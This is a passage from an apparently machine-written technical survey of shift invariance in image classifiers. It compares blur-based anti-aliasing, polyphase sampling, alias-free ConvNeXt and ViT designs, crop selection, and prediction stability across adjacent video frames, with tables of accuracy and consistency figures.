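| Bin-5 | 0.625, 0.875, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125 |

Both filters make the averages equal, but individual values still differ, and a later ReLU could turn that gap back into a difference between the averages. Bin-5 leaves half as large a gap as Tri-3.

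The blur has no weights to learn and adds little computation. In a VGG network for CIFAR-10, even a filter with seven fixed weights made classification only 12.3% slower. Zhang left the first convolution of ResNet-50 unchanged, because running it at every position of a full-sized image would take too much computation, but added a blur to the network's other four downsampling steps.

### Accuracy and consistency on ImageNet

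Zhang compared the retrained networks with PyTorch's pretrained ones. The table lists their accuracy, consistency under random crop shifts, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores, for which lower is better.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Mean corruption error | Mean flip rate | Mean top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 89.2% | 76.4% | 58.0% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-50, Rect-2 | 76.8% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 56.7% | 77.4% |
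| ResNet-50, Tri-3 | 76.8% | 90.9% | 73.7% | 51.9% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50, Bin-5 | 77.0% | 91.3% | 73.4% | 51.2% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 89.8% | – | – | – |

The three filters raised consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised it by only 0.6 points. With Bin-5, the flip probability fell from 10.8% to 8.7%, or by about a fifth.

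Accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because a blur discards information. Every score in the table improved, but stability, clean accuracy and corruption accuracy don't appear to be a single property, because they didn't improve in proportion to each other. The weakest filter produced about three quarters of the total gain in accuracy but only about a third of the gain in consistency.

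In all nine networks that Zhang tested, consistency was higher with Bin-5 than with Rect-2, while accuracy was higher in four and lower in five, mostly by tiny amounts. AlexNet's consistency rose from 78.2% to 82.5% with Bin-5, and its accuracy stayed at 56.6%. The ResNet-50 with blur was slightly less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-101 but changed its predictions less often.

### Other perturbations and corruptions

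The blur was meant to help with shifts, so its effect on other perturbations is a useful check on the explanation. These are ResNet-50's flip probabilities on ImageNet-P:

| Perturbation | Ordinary | Bin-5 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.86% | 3.78% | −22% |
| Rotation | 6.79% | 5.67% | −17% |
| Scaling | 11.32% | 9.45% | −17% |
| Tilt | 4.01% | 3.44% | −14% |
| Zoom blur | 4.29% | 3.72% | −13% |
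| Shot noise | 17.38% | 15.22% | −12% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.04% | 12.39% | −12% |
| Snow | 7.54% | 6.76% | −10% |
| Motion blur | 6.00% | 5.44% | −9% |
| Brightness | 3.03% | 3.15% | +4% |

Stability improved most under translation, followed by the other three geometric changes. Flips became more common only under brightness changes, which don't move anything in the picture. We would expect roughly this order if the blur worked mainly by reducing aliasing. There is no obvious reason why a general improvement in the classifier would help most with shifts.

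On ImageNet-C, the average error rate fell from 60.6% to 58.1%, with improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Error rates fell most for noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which add fine detail that a blur can suppress. For example, the error rate fell from 68.7% to 64.3% under Gaussian noise and from 55.2% to 50.8% under pixelation.

Errors and flips sometimes moved in opposite directions under the same type of change. With Bin-5, the error rate on brightened images fell from 32.0% to 31.5% even though flips increased. Under motion blur, the error rate rose from 61.4% to 61.6% even though flips decreased. Differences this small could come from ordinary variation between training runs, and the two benchmarks apply the changes at different strengths. On average, though, accuracy on corrupted images and stability both improved, and they improved most with the stronger filters.

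### Flips that remain

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's Bin-5 networks with their own one-pixel changes and called the effect of the blur relatively small. When they placed a shrunken photograph on a larger canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. With ordinary crops, the blurred networks almost never changed their predictions on typical photographs, but did so up to 20% of the time on the least typical ones.

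The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. PyTorch networks without blur changed their predictions on 18% to 20% of photographs with a black border, so the 15% figure is again a reduction of about a fifth. Zhang emphasised the improvement, while Azulay and Weiss emphasised how far the networks remained from invariance. The dependence on typicality also remained after blur was added, which suggests that the networks still rely on what they learned from familiar images.

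Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, found similar levels in their own black-border test. The fixed Bin-5 blur lowered the flip probability from 19.8% to 13.9% for ResNet-101 and from 17.7% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121. It made almost no difference for VGG16 (16.1% before and 16.0% after).

### Filters that adapt to the image or the layer

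A fixed filter blurs sharp edges as much as background noise. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, therefore added a small layer that predicts a separate filter at each position for each of eight channel groups. The predicted weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. The layer learned to blur fine texture more than smooth areas.

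They trained all versions of ResNet-101 in the same way, which makes this a fairer test of the fixed blur than a comparison with ready-trained networks:

| ResNet-101 | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy on video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 77.7% | 90.6% | 67.6% |
| Fixed 3 × 3 blur | 78.4% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed 5 × 5 blur | 77.7% | 91.8% | 67.0% |
| Adaptive 3 × 3 blur | 79.0% | 91.8% | 69.9% |
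| Adaptive 5 × 5 blur | 78.6% | 92.2% | 69.1% |

The fixed 5 × 5 blur raised consistency by 1.2 points without changing accuracy, but the network did slightly worse on video frames, which it had not seen in training. Adapting the filter added 0.6 to 0.9 points of accuracy over a fixed blur of the same size, but only 0.2 to 0.4 points of consistency. It also made the network about 50% slower than one with no blur.

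Hossain and colleagues adapted the filter to the layer instead. They found that deeper feature maps contain more fine detail, so they let the network learn how strong each blur should be, on condition that the strength increased with depth. They also replaced the ReLU with a function that levels off for large inputs, to limit the fast oscillations that nonlinearities create. Their results for ResNet-101 were:

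| ResNet-101 | Accuracy | Consistency, diagonal shift | Consistency, black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 77.4% | 90.0% | 80.2% |
| Fixed blur (Bin-5) | 77.4% | 91.3% | 86.1% |
| Content-adaptive blur | 79.3% | 92.2% | 85.9% |
| Depth-adaptive blur, ordinary ReLU | 80.0% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Depth-adaptive blur, new function | 81.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |

Depth-adaptive blur with an ordinary ReLU was 2.6 points more accurate than the fixed blur, but no more consistent under diagonal shifts. The fixed blur made the network more consistent without making it more accurate. The full method did best on every measure, including ImageNet-C, where the average error rate fell from 61.1% to 56.4%. It also lowered the average flip probability for ImageNet-P's four geometric perturbations from 6.3% to 4.2%, compared with 5.2% for the fixed blur.

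These results call for some caution. In the test of individual components, which supplies the fourth row of the table, the ordinary network's four scores are all exactly one point lower than in the main results. That is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a reporting error. The four-point gain in accuracy is also unusually large for such a small change to ResNet-101.

### Costs and cases without a benefit

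Stronger blur eventually lowers accuracy. Zhang trained a VGG network on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images and added a blur filter with seven weights. The network's consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, so almost two thirds of its flips disappeared, but its accuracy on shifted images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* compared filters of up to seven weights in AlexNet and ResNet, and three weights generally gave the best balance.

 

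According to that 2022 paper, filters with seven weights lose much of the fine detail. Hossain and colleagues found that with 7 × 7 filters, their depth-adaptive network had a consistency of 85.2% under diagonal shifts, which was worse than with no blur. They suggested that such a filter is too large for the deepest feature maps, which are only 14 positions wide.

Blur can also make a network less invariant to shifts if the network doesn't downsample. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) measured how similar a network's output stayed under shifts of up to 10 pixels. On handwritten digits, blur helped whether or not the network downsampled, but it helped more when the network did. On CIFAR-10, blur greatly reduced the invariance of a network that didn't downsample.

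In one recent test, BlurPool's combination of maximum and blur brought almost no benefit over ordinary max-pooling. In *UNet-AF*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026) built a network for sharpening blurred photographs in which every layer avoided aliasing, then changed only the pooling. They measured how closely the output moved with the input, including under shifts of a fraction of a pixel, on a scale where every 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error. Ordinary max-pooling scored 46.3 decibels, max-pooling with blur 47.0, and a nearly perfect filter without the maximum 81.6. The sharpened photographs were almost equally good in all three cases. The network doesn't produce labels, so the test didn't directly measure flips, but it shows that a small filter can leave a lot of aliasing behind.

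In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) also improved stability without improving performance. They changed the blur, stride, padding and other parts of a network that judges which of two distorted images looks more like an original. These changes reduced the share of judgements reversed by a one-pixel shift from 2.58% to 0.66%, while agreement with human judgements barely changed, from 70.5% to 70.4%.

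Greater invariance may have another drawback. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) found that networks invariant to cyclic shifts can be easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes. In the simplest case, a linear classifier that ignores position can use only an image's average brightness, which an attacker can change by altering every pixel very slightly.

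### What else the blur changes

Zhang compared networks retrained with blur against ready-trained baselines, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new training run. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* reported a mean corruption error of 71.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained for 180 passes through the data, better than the 73.4% of Zhang's Bin-5 network after the usual 90. Longer training can therefore improve corruption accuracy as much as blur does. When both networks were trained for 180 passes with extra data augmentation, blur still lowered the mean corruption error from 67.4% to 65.5% and the clean error rate from 22.8% to 21.6%.

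Zhang suggested that blur improves accuracy by acting as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. He found that the network's learned filters in other layers also became smoother. If any smoothing had this effect, it shouldn't matter much where the blur is applied. *Impact of Aliasing* tested this by blurring different parts of ResNet-50, whose accuracy without blur was 76.5%.

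In its experiments, blurring only the shortcut connections that downsample, whose 1 × 1 filters can't learn to blur, raised accuracy to 77.2%. Blurring only the max-pooling step gave 76.6%, hardly any gain, and blurring every convolutional layer lowered accuracy to between 61.5% and 74.2%. Blurring therefore helped mainly where the network couldn't prevent aliasing by itself. These experiments measured accuracy, not flips, so they can't show whether the same locations matter most for stability.

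Some of the gain in accuracy from blurring is independent of shift invariance. Chaman and Dokmanić added a slight blur to networks that were already exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, and accuracy still improved, so the gain couldn't have come from preventing prediction changes under those shifts.

Training for accuracy doesn't necessarily favour the most stable filter either. On CIFAR-10, Zhang let a network adjust its blur filter during training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% when the filter started as Tri-3, and from 98.4% to 97.3% when it started as Bin-5. Training rewarded correct labels but didn't directly reward stable predictions.

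Blur also averages out noise, an effect unrelated to shifts. If the noise at each position is independent, Rect-2 leaves 25% of its variance, Tri-3 14% and Bin-5 about 7%. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of effect by replacing the max-pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with average pooling. Accuracy on noisy images rose on all five datasets, including by 0.7 points for birds and 15.8 points for aircraft. Keeping a single value from each window, without averaging, brought no consistent gain. Blur can therefore improve corruption accuracy by suppressing noise and improve stability by reducing aliasing, so both can rise together even if neither causes the other.

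## Networks designed for exact shift invariance

Blurring makes predictions change less often but can't rule out changes, because a ReLU can turn the small differences that remain into a different average. Several groups have therefore built networks whose output provably stays the same under certain shifts. Each proof depends on conditions, some of which don't hold under ordinary camera movement.

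### Selecting the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić changed which values the network keeps, without removing the aliasing. With a stride of 2, a network can keep the values at either the odd or the even positions in a row. An ordinary network always keeps the same set of positions, even though shifting the row by one place swaps the values between the two sets.

Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares the norms of the two grids and keeps the grid with the larger one. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. In this example, the row moves to the right and wraps around:

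| | Original | Shifted by one | Shifted by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 4 |
| Odd-numbered places | 0, 5, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 5, 0 |
| Sum of their squares | 26 | 21 | 26 |
| Even-numbered places | 2, 1, 4, 0 | 0, 5, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 4 |
| Sum of their squares | 21 | 26 | 21 |
| Average if the odd-numbered places stay | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
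| Average if the larger norm stays | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The grid with the larger norm always holds the values 0, 5, 0, 1, but a shift of two places moves them one step along. A ReLU acts on each value separately, so it gives matching results for all three rows.

Sampling an image at a stride of 2 allows four possible grids, and a stride of s allows s². All channels of a feature map have to use the same grid. In a ResNet, where a shortcut carries each block's input past its main layers, the shortcut also has to use the grid that the main layers selected.

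A cyclic shift by any whole number of pixels is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged if the convolutions wrap around at the edges, each feature map's height and width are divisible by the stride, no two grids tie for the largest norm, and the network averages over all positions at the end. As with networks that don't downsample, this guarantee holds for any picture and any weights, even untrained ones.

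Violating these conditions had small but measurable effects. Ties affected 2 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in one version of the network and 10 in another. When Chaman and Dokmanić cropped CIFAR-10 images to 30 × 30 pixels, which produces feature maps with odd widths, consistency was 98.1% instead of 100%. An ordinary network scored 88.2% on the same images.

On ImageNet, polyphase selection raised ResNet-18's consistency under cyclic shifts from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. A blur filter with five weights gave almost the same accuracy, 66.9%, but a consistency of only 87.9%. Chaman and Dokmanić trained all these networks without random shifts, and the accuracy gain seems to depend on that. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random shifts, adding both polyphase selection and a slight blur changed ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.3% to 94.6% and ResNet-50's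 from 94.8% to 94.4%. Consistency still rose from about 98% to 100% in both.

The extra computation is modest. Classifying one image with ResNet-18 took 11.9 milliseconds instead of 8.2.

### Learning which grid to keep

The proof also works for rules other than keeping the grid with the largest norm, as long as the choice depends only on the values on each grid, and not on where the grid starts or how far its values have shifted. Chaman and Dokmanić tested five such rules on CIFAR-10, including keeping the grid with the smallest norm, and average accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 94.1%.

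Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, let the classifier learn the rule instead. A small network f, with two convolutional layers and a final average, computes a score for each grid xₖ. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(f(xₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ)).

The classifier keeps the grid with the highest probability. Because f uses the same weights for every grid and is shift invariant, a cyclic shift only reorders the scores, and the highest score still belongs to the same set of values. Setting f equal to the norm gives the original method.

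Choosing a single grid provides no gradient, the signal that networks learn from. During training, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues therefore blended the grids in partly random proportions based on the scores, and gradually moved the blend towards a single grid. In one test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.8% with the randomness and 93.2% without it.

Learning the rule instead of fixing it raised ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 67.1% to 67.4% without blur and from 67.6% to 68.5% with a two-weight blur. Consistency was 100% in every case. The learned rule was quite different from the fixed one. In a ResNet-101, it selected the grid with the largest norm only 20.6% of the time, less often than a random choice among four grids would. Replacing it with the fixed rule after training reduced accuracy from 78.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found no pattern that explained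 the learned rule's choices.

They also tested their method with ordinary zero padding and crop shifts, which the proof does not cover. Adding learned selection to a three-weight blur raised consistency from 90.9% to 91.4% in ResNet-50 and from 91.6% to 91.7% in ResNet-101. The method, which eliminates flips under cyclic shifts, therefore prevented very few additional flips when the picture's content changed at the border.

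Polyphase selection also suits vision transformers, because dividing an image into patches is a form of downsampling. In 2023, Ding and colleagues and the group that developed learned selection each adapted it to transformer layers. Shifman and Weiss list two of the resulting networks and measure consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts. One has 79.9% accuracy and 99.98% consistency, and the other has 77.5% accuracy and 100% consistency.

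### Controlling the frequencies that nonlinearities create

Polyphase selection does not guarantee invariance to a half-pixel shift, because such a shift creates new pixel values instead of moving the old ones to another grid. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) designed a convolutional network whose invariance guarantee also covers these shifts.

They treated a row of pixels x[n] as samples, spaced T apart, of a smooth curve z. Only one curve passes through all the samples without containing oscillations too fast for the grid. A shift by Δ then means moving along this curve and sampling it again:

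τ_Δ x[n] = z(nT + Δ),

where Δ can be any real number. A layer f is equivariant in this stricter sense if f(τ_Δ x) = τ_Δ f(x) for every Δ. The definition also covers the half steps that a one-pixel shift causes after downsampling, because the curve determines the values there. If every layer meets the definition, the average of the last feature map equals the average height of its curve, which moving the curve doesn't change.

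Convolutions that wrap around the edges and downsampling after an ideal filter already meet the requirement for exact shift invariance. Nonlinearities are harder to make compatible with it. A ReLU puts sharp corners in the signal, and these contain arbitrarily high frequencies. A finer grid would represent more of those frequencies, but no finite grid could represent them all.

Michaeli and colleagues replaced the nonlinearity with a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², and let the network learn the three coefficients separately for each channel. A polynomial of degree d can raise the highest frequency by a factor of d at most, so a moderately finer grid is enough. The procedure has four steps:

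1. Resample the feature map on a grid that is (d + 1)/2 times finer.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Filter out all frequencies above the original limit.
4. Return to the original grid.

Suppose the original grid can represent frequencies up to B. For d = 2, the finer grid can represent frequencies up to 1.5B, but squaring creates frequencies up to 2B. On the finer grid, a wave with a frequency F between 1.5B and 2B appears as a false wave of frequency 3B − F, which is at least 3B − 2B = B. The filter removes frequencies at or above B, including all the false waves, and the frequencies below B are correct.

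The network needed two more changes to ConvNeXt, the convolutional network it is based on. ConvNeXt rescales the values at each position by a different amount, which is another nonlinearity, so the modified network uses one scale for the whole layer instead. It also has an added nonlinearity before the first downsampling step, because filtering there would otherwise amount to shrinking the photograph before the network could use its fine detail.

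The table shows the ImageNet results after each successive change. All versions use convolutions that wrap around, and the shifts are cyclic.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| + polynomial | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| + ideal filter before downsampling | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| + extra nonlinearity in the first layer | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
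| + one scale per layer | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| + finer grid for the polynomial (complete network) | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt with polyphase selection | 82.11% | 99.998% | 93.2% |

The complete network is 1.08 points less accurate than the original. Michaeli and colleagues attributed most of the loss to the new scaling, which also made the network slightly less consistent. Exact invariance doesn't seem to be the reason, since the last change eliminated the remaining 3% of flips and raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

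Polyphase selection eliminated nearly all flips under whole-pixel shifts but only about 15% of those under half-pixel shifts. Its worst-case accuracy over a set of fractional shifts of up to one pixel was 76.3%, lower than the ordinary network's 77.8% and the alias-free network's 81.0%.

The alias-free network is guaranteed to be invariant only to cyclic shifts in which new pixel values are computed by ideal interpolation, not by a simpler average of neighbouring pixels. When Michaeli and colleagues placed a black margin around the images and shifted them using such averages, the network was no longer perfectly invariant. In the hardest version of the test, its worst-case accuracy was still more than 4 points higher than that of the other networks.

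Cyclic shifts sometimes occur naturally. Moving an object across a uniform background or turning a camera that records a full 360-degree panorama has the same effect as shifting the whole image cyclically.

### An alias-free vision transformer

Michaeli and Soudry later applied the same approach to transformers in *Alias-Free ViT*. They started from XCiT because its form of attention is already compatible with fractional shifts. Ordinary attention computes a weight for every pair of positions and passes the weights through a nonlinear function. XCiT computes a weight for every pair of channels:

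Aᵢⱼ = Σₙ Kᵢ(n) Qⱼ(n),

where K and Q are two sets of channels computed from the tokens and n runs over all positions. After a shift by a whole token, the sum contains the same terms in a different order. A fractional shift changes the individual terms, but it changes the phase of each wave in K and Q by the same amount, and these changes cancel in the sum. The weights are therefore shift invariant, and XCiT can apply any function to them without losing this property. It then uses them to mix a third set of channels in the same way at every position, so the result moves with the image.

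The other changes resemble those in the convolutional network, except that the transformer keeps its usual nonlinearity, GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. GELU can create arbitrarily high frequencies, so evaluating it on a finer grid reduces aliasing without eliminating it, and the transformer is only approximately invariant. A version of the smaller XCiT-Nano with polynomial nonlinearities throughout came closer to exact invariance. Its consistency under half-pixel shifts rose from 98.4% to 99.6%, but its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 65.8%.

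For XCiT-Small, the comparison on ImageNet was:

| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel grid | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Polyphase selection | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

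The flip probability under half-pixel shifts fell from 10.2% to 0.6%, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The main drawback is computation. The alias-free version took seven times as long to train as the ordinary one, and most of the extra time went into switching between grids. The alias-free convolutional network also took about five times as long to train as ConvNeXt.

The alias-free design can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the training. After pre-training on ImageNet, the alias-free XCiT-Small was slightly more accurate than the ordinary XCiT-Small on three smaller datasets, for example 93.0% against 92.6% on Stanford Cars. When both networks started from random weights, the alias-free version was less accurate on all three, for example 88.5% against 89.6% on Stanford Cars. Its consistency under cyclic shifts was at least 99.5% in every case.

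### What happens under crop shifts

Shifman and Weiss tested the alias-free convolutional network on crop shifts, using the same 1,000 photographs as for the other networks. For 10.2% of the photographs, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the nearest neighbour of the network's representation. The predicted label changed less often. It stayed the same after 99.05% of random one-pixel shifts, and for 97.3% of the photographs it stayed the same after every one-pixel shift.

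The network's flip probability was thus about 1%, compared with 3.9% for the small ConvNeXt in the same test. The design prevented about three quarters of the flips even where its guarantee fails. The benefit was smaller with crop shifts of up to nine pixels, where the network's flip probability was 3.4%, about half of ConvNeXt's 7.2%.

The designers' own results are consistent with this. Michaeli and colleagues reported that, under crop shifts of up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of ConvNeXt with wrap-around convolutions and 2 points higher than that of ConvNeXt with polyphase selection. The alias-free network led only once shifts reached two pixels, because the other networks were more accurate on unshifted images. *Alias-Free ViT* reports that the alias-free transformer had the highest worst-case accuracy of the six transformers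 it compared under crop shifts of up to six pixels.

No network can be both accurate and exactly invariant to all crop shifts, because a large enough shift removes the object from the picture. Small shifts keep most of the content in view, so a different kind of solution may work for them.

### Choosing the crop before classification

Shifman and Weiss proposed leaving the classifier unchanged and controlling which part of the picture it receives. Their method, robust inference by crop selection, scores every possible smaller crop and classifies only the one with the highest score. The score must be deterministic, so that the same pixels always receive the same score. If the camera's view shifts by one pixel, most of the earlier crops are still available with the same scores, so the classifier usually receives exactly the same input.

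The score does not have to locate the object. One of the two versions multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers, adds the results and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a filter that responds to large blobs, so it is more likely to select an object.

The bound comes from counting crops. Let the image be n pixels wide and the crop k pixels wide, so that the crop has m = n − k + 1 possible positions in each direction. If the image can shift by up to Δ pixels either way, the shifted versions together contain (m + 2Δ)² crops, of which (m − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the crop with the highest score overall is one of these, every version selects it and the prediction can't change. Assuming that the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop, the share of images whose prediction survives every shift is at least

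((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))².

Shifman and Weiss used n = 224 and k = 140, which gives m = 85. The bound is (83/87)², or 91.0%, for one-pixel shifts and 42.3% for shifts of up to nine pixels. The actual shares are usually higher because a classifier often gives the same label to two different crops.

Unlike invariance to cyclic shifts, this guarantee covers at least a certain share of images rather than every image, and it depends on an assumption about where the highest scores fall. But it applies to crop shifts and to any classifier.

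The crop size determines the balance between stability and accuracy. A smaller crop has more possible positions, which raises the bound, but it contains less of the picture. A crop of 140 × 140 pixels keeps only 39% of the area of a 224 × 224 image. Taking a standard 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image shouldn't reduce accuracy, but the bound for one-pixel shifts would be only 78%.

The results for one-pixel crop shifts, with the random score, were:

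| Network | Accuracy | Label consistency | Worst-case label consistency | Worst-case nearest-neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| DINOv2, crop selection | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, crop selection | 78.1% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 94.5% |

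For DINOv2, crop selection removed about four fifths of the flips and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, or 1.7 with the blob filter. ConvNeXt-L lost 5.4 points with the random score and 4.5 with the blob filter, although Shifman and Weiss described the loss as negligible for any classifier. The method needs no retraining, but it works much better with a classifier that can recognise objects in small crops.

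The method can also guarantee exact invariance to cyclic shifts. If crops can wrap around the edges, every shifted version of an image contains the same set of crops, so the highest-scoring crop is always the same. With wrapped crops, DINOv2 had a consistency of 100% and an accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.1% without the method. As with polyphase selection, the guarantee covers only shifts by a whole number of pixels.

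### Stability without higher accuracy

ConvNeXt with polyphase selection provides the clearest evidence so far that stability can change independently of accuracy. Its accuracy was within 0.01 points of the ordinary network's, but its flip probability under whole-pixel cyclic shifts fell from 5.2% to 0.002%. The sampling grid must cause almost all of the ordinary network's flips under these shifts, since changing how the network selects the grid removed them.

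Predictions can also remain stable under shifts when accuracy falls sharply. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, which reduced the accuracy of all their ResNet-18 networks to between 44% and 48%. The networks with polyphase selection still had a consistency of 100%, but consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% in a network with blur and from 97.8% to 84.9% in one trained on random shifts. In the latter two networks, stability depended partly on how familiar the images were, as accuracy does, and polyphase selection removed that dependence.

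The crop-shift results support the same point for non-cyclic shifts, though less clearly. The alias-free ConvNeXt was 9 points less accurate than DINOv2 but changed its predictions less than half as often. Among the unmodified networks in the same test, the more accurate ones were generally more stable.

Corruption accuracy is harder to assess, because Michaeli and colleagues used ImageNet-C mainly to test whether invariance to shifts survives corruption. Shifts never reduced the alias-free network's accuracy, however degraded the images were. In the other networks, the loss from fractional shifts grew with the strength of the corruption, from about 5% of their accuracy on clean images to as much as 23%. Corruption can therefore make an ordinary network less stable under shifts, which would produce a correlation between the two measures. But a shift-invariant network isn't necessarily more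 accurate on corrupted images, because noise or fog can still make it predict the wrong label at every position.

Chaman and Dokmanić found that combining polyphase selection with blur gave the highest accuracy on images with small patches erased. But neither they nor *Alias-Free ViT* reported results on ImageNet-C, so it is unclear whether exact invariance improves accuracy on corrupted images, as Zhang's blur did.

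## Natural variation: adjacent video frames

The changes between neighbouring video frames are real, unlike those in ImageNet-P, so researchers don't have to guess which perturbations matter or how strong to make them. But several things usually change at once, including the object itself. In a third of a second, a dog can turn away from the camera or a car can leave the picture, so a changed prediction may be correct.

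Azulay and Weiss had shown predictions flipping in a few hand-picked YouTube videos. In 2019, two studies measured the problem on thousands of videos. Their results look very different, with one finding a loss of about 3% and the other a loss of about 15 percentage points.

### Neighbours of correctly classified frames

Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 video segments of everyday objects, each 15 to 20 seconds long. They randomly chose 56,209 frames from separate shots, called anchor frames, and divided them into training and test sets. To measure stability, they also took the five frames before and the five frames after each anchor at 15 frames a second, so the furthest neighbours were a third of a second away.

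They trained each of their 12 architectures on the anchor frames twice, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Training on video frames was important because the accuracy of networks trained only on ImageNet dropped by an average of 27% on this task. The models that started from random weights reached accuracies of 72.5% to 80.4%, and the pretrained models reached 83.9% to 88.7%.

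Their measure of stability was

P(f(x′) = y | f(x) = y),

where x is the anchor, x′ a neighbour and y the true label. In words, it is the accuracy on the neighbour when the model has classified the anchor correctly.

The further apart two frames were in time, the more often the model got the second one wrong. For frames up to 0.3 seconds away, the best models lost about 3% of their correct predictions. The anchor frames were chosen at random, so their neighbours are no harder to classify on average, and about as many predictions must change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A model with an accuracy of 88.7% therefore has a flip probability of at least 5%.

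Gu and colleagues also compared these failures with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered very slightly to mislead a network. These attacks usually change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel value averaged 213, and only 1.6% of the pairs stayed within that limit of 16. Among pairs in which the model got the anchor right and the neighbour wrong, fewer than 0.01% stayed within it.

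Adjacent video frames can differ greatly in some pixel values and still look the same to people. When the dark edge of an object moves by one pixel across a bright background, the pixels along that edge change almost completely, yet nobody would notice. A network made robust to small changes in pixel values therefore has no guarantee of stability on video.

Gu and colleagues found no training technique that helped all 12 architectures. One technique, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and an attacked copy. It improved the stability of MobileNet, a small network, by 0.8 points. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, improved ResNet-152 by 1.2 points, and a penalty on large scores improved VGG19 by 1.3. They tried 25 settings for each technique, so a few gains of about a point could easily arise by chance.

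### The worst of twenty neighbours

Nobody had checked the neighbouring frames in this study, so some of the 3% loss could have come from frames that really were different. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) therefore built two human-reviewed datasets. ImageNet-Vid-Robust uses videos from ImageNet-Vid, an object-detection dataset, and YTBB-Robust uses videos from YouTube-BoundingBoxes.

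They chose one random anchor frame per video and took the ten frames on either side, which usually span about a third of a second in each direction. Four expert reviewers compared each neighbour with its anchor. They rejected a pair if the label was wrong, if there was significant movement or a significant change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. The reviewers saw one pair at a time because people often miss large changes when they watch a whole sequence. They discussed every doubtful pair and kept it only if a strict majority considered the frames similar.

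The reviewers rejected about 19% of the 71,660 pairs. The final datasets have 3,139 anchor frames and 57,897 images. The reviewers also corrected the labels of 834 (41%) of the anchors they kept from YouTube-BoundingBoxes. That dataset gave each frame only one label, even if the frame showed several kinds of object. Shankar and colleagues accepted any label that matched an object in the frame, so switching between two correct labels did not count as an error.

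Their measure, pm-k accuracy (for "plus or minus k frames"), replaces each anchor with the neighbour on which the classifier does worst:

pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ),

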